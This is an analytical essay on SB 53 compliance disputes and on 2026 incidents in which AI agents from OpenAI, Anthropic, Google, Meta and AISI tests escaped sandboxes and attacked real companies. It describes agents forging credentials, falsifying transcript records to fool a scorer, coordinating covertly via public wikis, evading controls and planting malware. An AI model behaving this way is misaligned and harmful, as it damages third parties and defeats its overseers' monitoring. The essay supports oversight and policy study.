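The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, based it on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI had not yet published its compliance framework. The Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High", and Midas said the company appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

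OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

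The first of Midas's two further arguments was that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. That weakens OpenAI's case, though a court might still accept its conclusion as a reasonable judgement made in good faith.

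The other argument, which seems stronger, was that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. If a company can decide what its promise means in the document published with the new model, the promise doesn't constrain the decision to release it.

The second complaint, in September, concerned the new compliance framework. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model in four categories and give it a risk tier in each. The company had since released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers or had sections matching the four categories.

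OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It also said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the compliance framework explained how its practices aligned with regulations.

The compliance framework does not quite promise a tier in every category, since OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It has defined none for manipulation, and it calls most of those for loss of control "exploratory". OpenAI therefore has a reasonable defence if the complaint is only about missing labels. For cybersecurity, readers also lose little from the omission, because the "critical" rating describes much the same abilities as the top tier.

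The complaint is stronger on loss of control. According to Midas, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so readers have no other rating to consult. OpenAI wrote in the compliance framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it documents the results of its assessments in the transparency reports California requires companies to publish. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published at least a summary of the result. If it didn't assess the model for that risk, it doesn't seem to have followed its own framework. OpenAI could still argue that other tests in the system card addressed loss of control.

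Neither complaint had led to a public ruling when Fortune reported on it. In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. A complaint can therefore stay unresolved for months without the public knowing whether the government is examining it.

### Does the law reward vague wording?

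A company can reduce its legal risk under SB 53 by keeping its promises or by promising less, and promising less is usually easier. The September complaint was possible only because OpenAI had published a set of tiers that Midas could look for in the system cards.

The opposing argument relies partly on SB 53's ban on misleading statements, since a vague description of safeguards can still mislead people. OpenAI made the kind of statement the ban covers when it told journalists it was confident of its compliance.

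But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a vague promise can reasonably be read in more ways. A company that words its promises loosely can therefore more easily defend a later denial that it broke them. The ban probably does more to deter false claims about specific tests than to deter companies from leaving out the specifics.

The other reply is that public comparison rewards precision. Researchers score frameworks against each other, journalists report on the gaps, and a company that wants a reputation for safety benefits from making promises that others can check. Anthropic publishes copies of most RSP revisions with every change marked, although no law requires it. Unclear wording also hurt OpenAI in February, when it had to say publicly that its own safety policy was ambiguous.

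Outsiders can make comparisons only if they have enough information and a way to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because little information was public and no standard audits existed. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a developer can satisfy the letter of a statute with its own attestations, which outsiders can't easily check. Some claims are hard to check even for evaluators with good access to a model, because a model that hides a goal during testing can produce the same results as one with no hidden goal.

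The evidence so far favours the argument that companies write vaguely when a document is legally binding. Public comparison seems to encourage precision more in voluntary documents, where a specific promise earns a company recognition and carries less legal risk. If so, even with the law in place, the detail could stay in policies that companies can freely rewrite.

### What the measurements show

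Zhu's study comes closest to a before-and-after test of the laws. Zhu collected twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions, using AI models for much of the coding. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength, consequences, public disclosure or the people responsible. Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned of the change and its direction from the company's own changelog or announcement.

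Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Readers could not have identified 64% of those changes and their direction from the company's account. For 30%, the account didn't mention the general topic. Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

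The results before and after SB 53 took effect were:

| | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that readers could not fully identify | 60% of 153 | 67% of 239 |
| Material changes the account did not mention even in general terms | 23% | 35% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% of 144 | 72% of 162 |

The comparison gives no sign that the law made companies more open about their revisions, and only weak evidence that it made them less open. The first two rows compare only three revisions with five, and Zhu draws no causal conclusion. SB 53's duty to justify changes probably didn't apply to one of the five, RSP 3.0. The comparison also leaves out four smaller RSP revisions from 2026 for which Anthropic published marked-up copies. Including them would lower the later figures somewhat.

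No human other than Zhu checked the coding independently. When two other AI models recoded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard scale, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. They agreed much more closely on which changes were material.

The legal requirements may partly explain this. SB 53 requires only a justification, and the EU Code requires a changelog covering how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a paragraph about its general reasons. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change and its direction.

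In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies that had signed at least part of the EU Code scored on average 11.2 points higher, out of 100, than those that hadn't. Wan and colleagues do not attribute this gap to the Code, mainly because of the timing. They assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, but the Code came out in July, midway through their work, and penalties were still a year away. The AI Act also requires developers to publish relatively little. Their judgement is more persuasive because one of the index's leaders had helped to write the Code.

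The groups were also very small, with eight signatories and five non-signatories. Removing IBM, a signatory that scored 95, would shrink the gap to about 4 points, while removing AI21 Labs, the highest-scoring non-signatory, would widen it to about 19. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Wan and colleagues found that the Code influenced what companies wrote about. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the Code named it as a systemic risk, and Anthropic later did much the same.

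The 2025 index is more useful as a baseline for later editions. Only four of its thirteen companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their flagship model for risks before release and published the results when it came out. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish at least a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. If the law is making disclosure fuller, Google and Meta should start to earn the index's point for this.

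## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and why California's law did not require a report

In May 2026, OpenAI's compliance framework promised that the company would report safety incidents to the authorities when the law required it. Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Cal OES, which receives incident reports under SB 53, considered that the law did not require a report. The public learned of the breach first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI.

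### Who knew and who spoke

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use and was running the models as agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The agents attacked Hugging Face to find information that would help them cheat on the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

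The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed or did what | Who else learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, both without permission | OpenAI mentions nobody outside the company |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test | OpenAI mentions nobody outside the company |
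| 5–6 July | OpenAI staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service, and took it offline | JFrog, which makes the service, learned of the flaw |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had cut off the intruders on 13 July, announced a breach | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI staff connected their own agents to the breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |
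| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published theirs | The public |

OpenAI was the first to detect the misbehaviour, by about seven weeks, but Hugging Face was the first to detect the break-in and publish anything. Its announcement described an autonomous AI attacker without naming OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its own role only because agents were by then attacking its systems too, which set off an alert on 19 July.

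OpenAI went public quickly, a day after making the connection, but staying silent would have been risky. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

OpenAI took longer to disclose the earlier warnings. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes pressure on the company within days of its announcement. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It described some of the earlier activity at a security conference in early August and published the 37-page report three weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepted this, writing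 that it should have responded sooner to some early signals and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board.

### Why the categories that require harm did not apply

The categories for model weights and loss of control both require a death or bodily injury, and the breach caused neither. It therefore did not count as a loss of control under the law, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, since they left their sandbox and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

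The catastrophic risk category comes closer to applying because it covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but it also requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. This was a serious breach for Hugging Face, but far below the legal threshold.

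The July 2025 draft of SB 53 still covered damage to money or property rights. The breach would probably have counted under that draft, because Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace stolen credentials.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

This leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require harm. It applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

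In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in July that the breach might meet one or more of these elements but was much less likely to meet them all. They thought that cheating on a developer's test with stolen information might count as deception, but the agents may also have simply used every available means to solve the task. The public evidence at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

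*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), one of the August reports, describes agents that believed OpenAI's automated scorer would read the record of each run to check for cheating. Some of these agents developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%.

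This is good evidence that the agents used deceptive techniques, but weaker evidence that they used them to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Where agents explained why they wanted to tamper with the record, they were always trying to fool the scorer, not a human. OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and is neither a control nor a monitor. It could add that its scorer never checked the transcripts, so the agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

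Those replies are reasonable but not decisive. The scorer belonged to OpenAI, and a false record would mislead any employee who later read it. SB 53 also refers to techniques used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, which seems to describe the purpose of the techniques. If so, a technique would count even if it failed.

OpenAI's technical report may contain stronger evidence. On 26 June agents presented a forged credential to one of the company's internal services and received administrator rights. On 13 July they stole a signing key and forged more credentials. The agents got past real controls by presenting something false, and the words of the law fit a forged credential quite well. The main objection is that nearly every hack of a developer's systems involves some trick of this kind, and legislators who wanted to cover hacking could have said so.

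The law covers only deception against the model's own developer, so some of the deception clearly doesn't count. For example, one agent attached a harmless-looking description to a malicious code change at Hugging Face.

In July it was mostly a guess that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI in the sense the law requires, but the August evidence makes it more likely than not.

### Does the exception for evaluations apply?

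KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If that were right, the exclusion alone would explain why the law did not require a report.

Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. The law excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, its designers had not contemplated an attack on a real company.

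The August reports support the narrower reading. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions told agents to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Those instructions make it hard to describe the test as designed to elicit cheating.

A better argument for the exception is based on the test's difficulty. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues think that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. So the test did elicit cheating, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and the impossible tasks were included by accident.

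Some of the misbehaviour also happened during training, including the first unauthorised messages in May. The exception wouldn't cover agents' deception there unless OpenAI had built the training exercise to test for deception.

### Did the deception show greater catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in AI make models more capable of causing harm, so a display of hacking skill can't be enough on its own. The breach injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, so they thought it was far from a catastrophe.

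OpenAI's later statements make that harder to maintain. It called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It also wrote that models are reaching a level that could allow for "real loss of control". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the breach a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and suggested that it might be the last one we get. These statements are relevant to SB 53 because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that carry out cyberattacks without oversight or evade their developer's control.

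OpenAI has at least two good replies. One is that the agents ran without its normal protections. In a later test, the company found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. But the law covers models used internally, where OpenAI had chosen not to apply those protections.

The other reply is stronger. SB 53 covers a model's deception of its developer only if the model deceives "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. People were alarmed by how well the agents hacked and how many of them worked together. The falsified records were minor by comparison. If a court considered only the deception, it could easily find that the risk had not materially increased. The forged credentials are harder to separate from the rest of the breach because they gave the agents more power over OpenAI's systems.

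The August facts therefore change Arnold and Llerena's answer but do not reverse it. The case for a duty to report went from weak in July to respectable by the end of August, although OpenAI could still reasonably have concluded that it had no duty.

The definition of a reportable incident is a problem because evidence of deception may emerge only after the reporting deadline. If OpenAI discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report ended on 4 August. The first outside investigators did not arrive until 29 July, and the evidence of falsified records became public four weeks after that. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help people discover such things.

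### What Cal OES and its critics said

At a joint hearing of two California State Assembly committees on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He described the recent disclosures by AI companies as voluntary. He also mentioned that OpenAI had detected similar behaviour in the weeks before the attack, so Cal OES knew this by the time of the hearing.

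Snow didn't say which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, listed several, including death or injury to 50 people and a billion dollars in damage. Nobody at the hearing mentioned deception. The official background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left deception out, summarising the duty as a requirement to report death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

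This omission is significant because deception was the only category that could have applied. Cal OES may have considered it privately, but the state has given no public reason for rejecting it, and the hearing took place 16 days before the most relevant evidence came out. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the law.

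OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that he couldn't give a definitive legal classification until the investigation was over.

Bauer-Kahan said the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack that did less than a billion dollars of damage. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. She asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the state's portal, and he answered only that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. She overstated the threshold for loss of control, since a single injury is enough. But her main criticism is correct, because an AI could shut down a large company's systems for a week without the law requiring a report.

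Bauer-Kahan also expected OpenAI's voluntary report to be more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. She was probably right, given how little California asks for on its form. Arnold and Llerena listed what officials would need to know, including whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, how long it took to detect the breach and how quickly it told the victims. OpenAI's report covers all three at least in part. OpenAI chose to publish this information, and another developer might not.

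Snow said Cal OES was reviewing the thresholds and would work with legislators on any changes needed. Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong, though he didn't consider the work finished. After the August reports, he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the breach. That claim is worth checking because Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right.

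### Would the earlier bills have required a report?

The original version of New York's RAISE Act is easier to apply, because the breach fits two of the Act's four kinds of reportable event. The agents broke into another company without being asked to, and a technical control failed when they got out of the sandbox.

Under the original RAISE definition, OpenAI could still have disputed that the breach was evidence of increased risk, but this would have been much harder than under SB 53. The definition did not require the increase to be "material", and the evidence could come from the whole event, not just the deception. In under 13 hours, with no human directing them, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several server clusters. OpenAI also called the breach a warning shot for the world, which would have made it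 hard to deny that it was evidence of increased risk.

The original RAISE Act would probably have required a report, assuming New York could demand one about an unreleased model that a California company was testing internally. It was due to take effect in March 2026, so it would have been in force before the July breach if legislators had not changed it.

New York's bill might even have required a report before the attack. On 5 July OpenAI's staff found that someone had taken over an internal service, and they had already linked agents in a hacking test to suspicious activity in June. If that was enough to start the bill's 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report to New York by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. But the evidence of increased risk was weaker then, and OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood what the agents were doing. State officials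 would also probably not have read a short notice and intervened within three days.

SB 1047's list of incidents was very similar, so Wiener is probably right that the bill would have covered the breach. California officials would then have received a report, but the bill might not have prevented the attack or let the public learn of it sooner.

Other supporters of SB 1047 make larger claims. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and a duty to prevent such incidents. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

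The bill's ban on releasing dangerous models would have made no difference to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down probably wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI could already stop its tests and did so once it understood the problem. OpenAI's failure was that it didn't act on the behaviour its staff noticed in May and June. An outside auditor who examined how OpenAI escalated warnings might have found that weakness, but only if the audit came at the right time and covered the right team.

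### What the outside investigators could examine

At the August hearing, Lindsay said that OpenAI did not want to "mark our own homework" and pointed to its outside advisers. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of the intrusion, but OpenAI's lawyers had hired the firm to assist them. METR and Redwood Research were more independent. They published their own 91-page report and took no payment, although they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

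Their investigation was narrow. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, after an original plan for two. They had agreed to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. (Mission Local describes this as limiting the investigators to 18 days, but that is the length of the period they could study.) The questions covered:

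- which models took part and what instructions they had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned and worked together
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether the test itself contributed, a question that OpenAI added

The investigators could not examine the warnings in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or how well the company investigated and fixed the problem. They also did not look at whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

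OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and let them question nine of its researchers. But they couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

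The investigators acknowledged two further weaknesses. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was far too much to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also wrote that some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They still stood by their conclusions.

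Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of events before 26 June. OpenAI has not explained in its published accounts which team saw the agents' messages in May, whom that team told, or why on-call staff let the test continue in June. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Calvin told Mission Local that it is still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

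## Who detected and who first published the other incidents of 2026

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, other developers had a reason to search their own test records. By mid-October at least ten more cases of AI agents acting beyond their tasks had become public, several of which predated the Hugging Face breach. The developer was the first to publish in only four of the ten, and no law clearly required anyone to report any of them.

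### Anthropic's search of its old tests

On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three break-ins at real organisations. On 27 July it contacted the organisations and Irregular, the security firm that had built the tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

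The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, where a model breaks into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

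Anthropic detected these incidents and was the first to publish them, and without its review they might never have become public. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. PyPI's automated security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but apparently nobody had connected it to an AI model. Anthropic published the incidents six days after finding them. Finding them had taken much longer, since the earliest dated from April.

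Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, added a fourth break-in to those in the July account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. The AI agents that searched the records in July had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases of similar or worse severity.

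The July account was also too favourable to the models. Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had treated the research model's decision to stop as encouraging, but that decision may have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points in the incident. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which was not in the July post.

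Anthropic blamed these problems partly on its wish to disclose quickly. That is plausible, and a fast account that is corrected later is probably more useful to the public than a complete one that takes months. But readers got the corrections only because Anthropic chose to keep investigating and publishing. The EU Code requires follow-up reports, but these go to officials.

### One testing firm, four developers

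Irregular's tests also led to break-ins by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a list of these incidents, records that OpenAI had published its case by 5 August. In that case, as in one of Anthropic's, the fictional target's name matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real site.

The Information first reported Meta's case in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. According to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, The Information's unnamed sources said that the model had breached another company and changed its internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta confirmed the hack on 5 August. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called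 Meta's statement very brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would issue a full retrospective, so it may have planned to publish eventually. It is unclear when Meta first learned of the hack.

In May, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public code repository in the other two. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July. Google decided not to publish it, but confirmed the hacks on 18 September, about seven weeks after learning of them, when The Wall Street Journal asked about them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits the Journal with the first report.

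Google's reason for not disclosing the intrusions was that Gemini had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the target was real. The state laws take a similar approach, mostly requiring a report only after someone has been hurt. But the reason is weak, because guessable passwords and exposed credentials endanger a company even if the first intruder leaves. Anthropic had also published a case in which its model stopped on its own. The two developers had used the same testing firm and seen similar behaviour, but they made opposite decisions about disclosure.

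Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July, and Google heard about its own incidents within days. Irregular may well have gone back through its tests for other clients after hearing from Anthropic, which could explain how Google found out and why the OpenAI and Meta cases surfaced in early August. This is an inference from the timing. If it is right, OpenAI's announcement on 21 July indirectly exposed incidents at three other developers and another at OpenAI itself.

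### The British government's own incident

On 28 July, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. No developer detected the incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped every run within an hour. They later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

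AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so no agent had to escape containment. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It invented people to vouch for the code, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI told GitHub and published its report on 4 August, seven days after the alert.

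Someone outside AISI probably noticed the attack first. Willison describes an illustration from AISI's technical report in which another GitHub user publicly warns that the code contains malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to endorse its own code. This all happened before AISI stopped the runs, so the warning most likely came before the alert. But the user had no obvious way to know that an AI agent in a government test had written the malware.

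In several other cases, outsiders also detected the incident but could not tell at first which company's model was responsible. PyPI's systems caught a malicious package, for example, and Hugging Face caught an intruder. The developer or tester usually has the records that identify the model, so its decision to publish matters even when someone else has already seen the damage.

### The German wiki

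In the German wiki case, outsiders worked out that OpenAI was responsible. Its agents were doing timed web research and were apparently supposed to read websites without posting anything. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that OpenAI seems to have blocked the type of web request that normally submits content. But some old wiki software also accepts edits through the type that normally just fetches a page, and the agents found such wikis and used them to pass each other answers.

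The agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant site for German-speaking programmers, on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting the posts. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When one of them worked out that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically, it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Apart from a short burst in early July, it did not resume. The agents had left about 17,000 posts on DseWiki and about 18,000 across all the sites the researchers had found by then.

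The public heard nothing until 4 September. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen had searched for stray AI agents after the Hugging Face breach. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what sorts of website an agent could write to if it was only allowed to read, and its suggestions included old wikis. They found the posts in late August and shared their report with Reuters. About half of the account names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI.

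OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day but did not say when it had found out. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said company officials had known for weeks. The visits on 21 June suggest that some employees knew 75 days before the report came out.

OpenAI said it did not announce the wiki episode separately because it considered the episode similar to examples of misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) that it had already published. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to cover in publications such as system cards, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the full statement.

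This distinction has some merit, since the agents broke into Hugging Face, whereas most of what they did on the wiki was closer to spam. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the episode doesn't fit neatly into any of the EU Code's reporting categories either.

But OpenAI's classification mainly reflected what had happened to OpenAI, and the wiki's operator saw it differently. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Satter and Seetharaman that the operator had spent hours cleaning up and that OpenAI had not been in touch (*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). The agents had also shared ways to cheat, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, which are arguably more worrying than the spam. Once a company classifies an episode as research, it has no deadline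 for telling anyone, so the finding may not appear until the next system card, or at all.

The stated reason may also be incomplete. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said OpenAI kept the episode quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people told them that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison found the idea of a deliberate cover-up hard to understand because the evidence was on public websites. OpenAI explained itself only after the researchers had published, so its account deserves some caution.

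US law probably didn't require a report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that the country's transparency laws would not cover these events. California's deception category comes closer to covering them than his comment suggests. One trick the agents shared was to disguise blocked web requests as traffic to a permitted Microsoft address. That looks like a deceptive technique for subverting OpenAI's controls, and the agents were doing web research, not taking a test designed to elicit deception, which the category excludes. The main obstacle is that the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and cheating at research questions is poor evidence of that.

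Other people then traced the agents to more sites. Within a week, six groups of investigators had found more than ten, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Von Arx's group counted 23. These totals are uncertain, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that volunteers had not linked most of their finds to any company.

Willison's list includes three later cases. In mid-September, three of the four wiki researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a registry for Ruby software, in May. In early October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own sites and found that OpenAI agents had edited pages and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool. Anthropic was the first to publish the third case. On 9 October it described some unauthorised activity by its agents without naming the websites,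 and the New York Times later reported, citing two sources, that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases in order of publication. The delay runs from the first known detection to the first public report. "EU duty arguable" means that whether an EU duty applied depends on disputed questions, such as whether the AI Act covers a developer's own tests.

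| Case | Who noticed, and when | Who published first, and when | Delay in days | Did a law clearly require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | OpenAI saw agents misbehaving in late May; Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | About 50 from OpenAI's first sighting; 3 from Hugging Face's response | No; EU duty arguable |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 6 | No; EU duty arguable |
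| UK government test | AISI, 28 July; a GitHub user probably saw the malware earlier | AISI, 4 August | 7 from AISI's alert | No |
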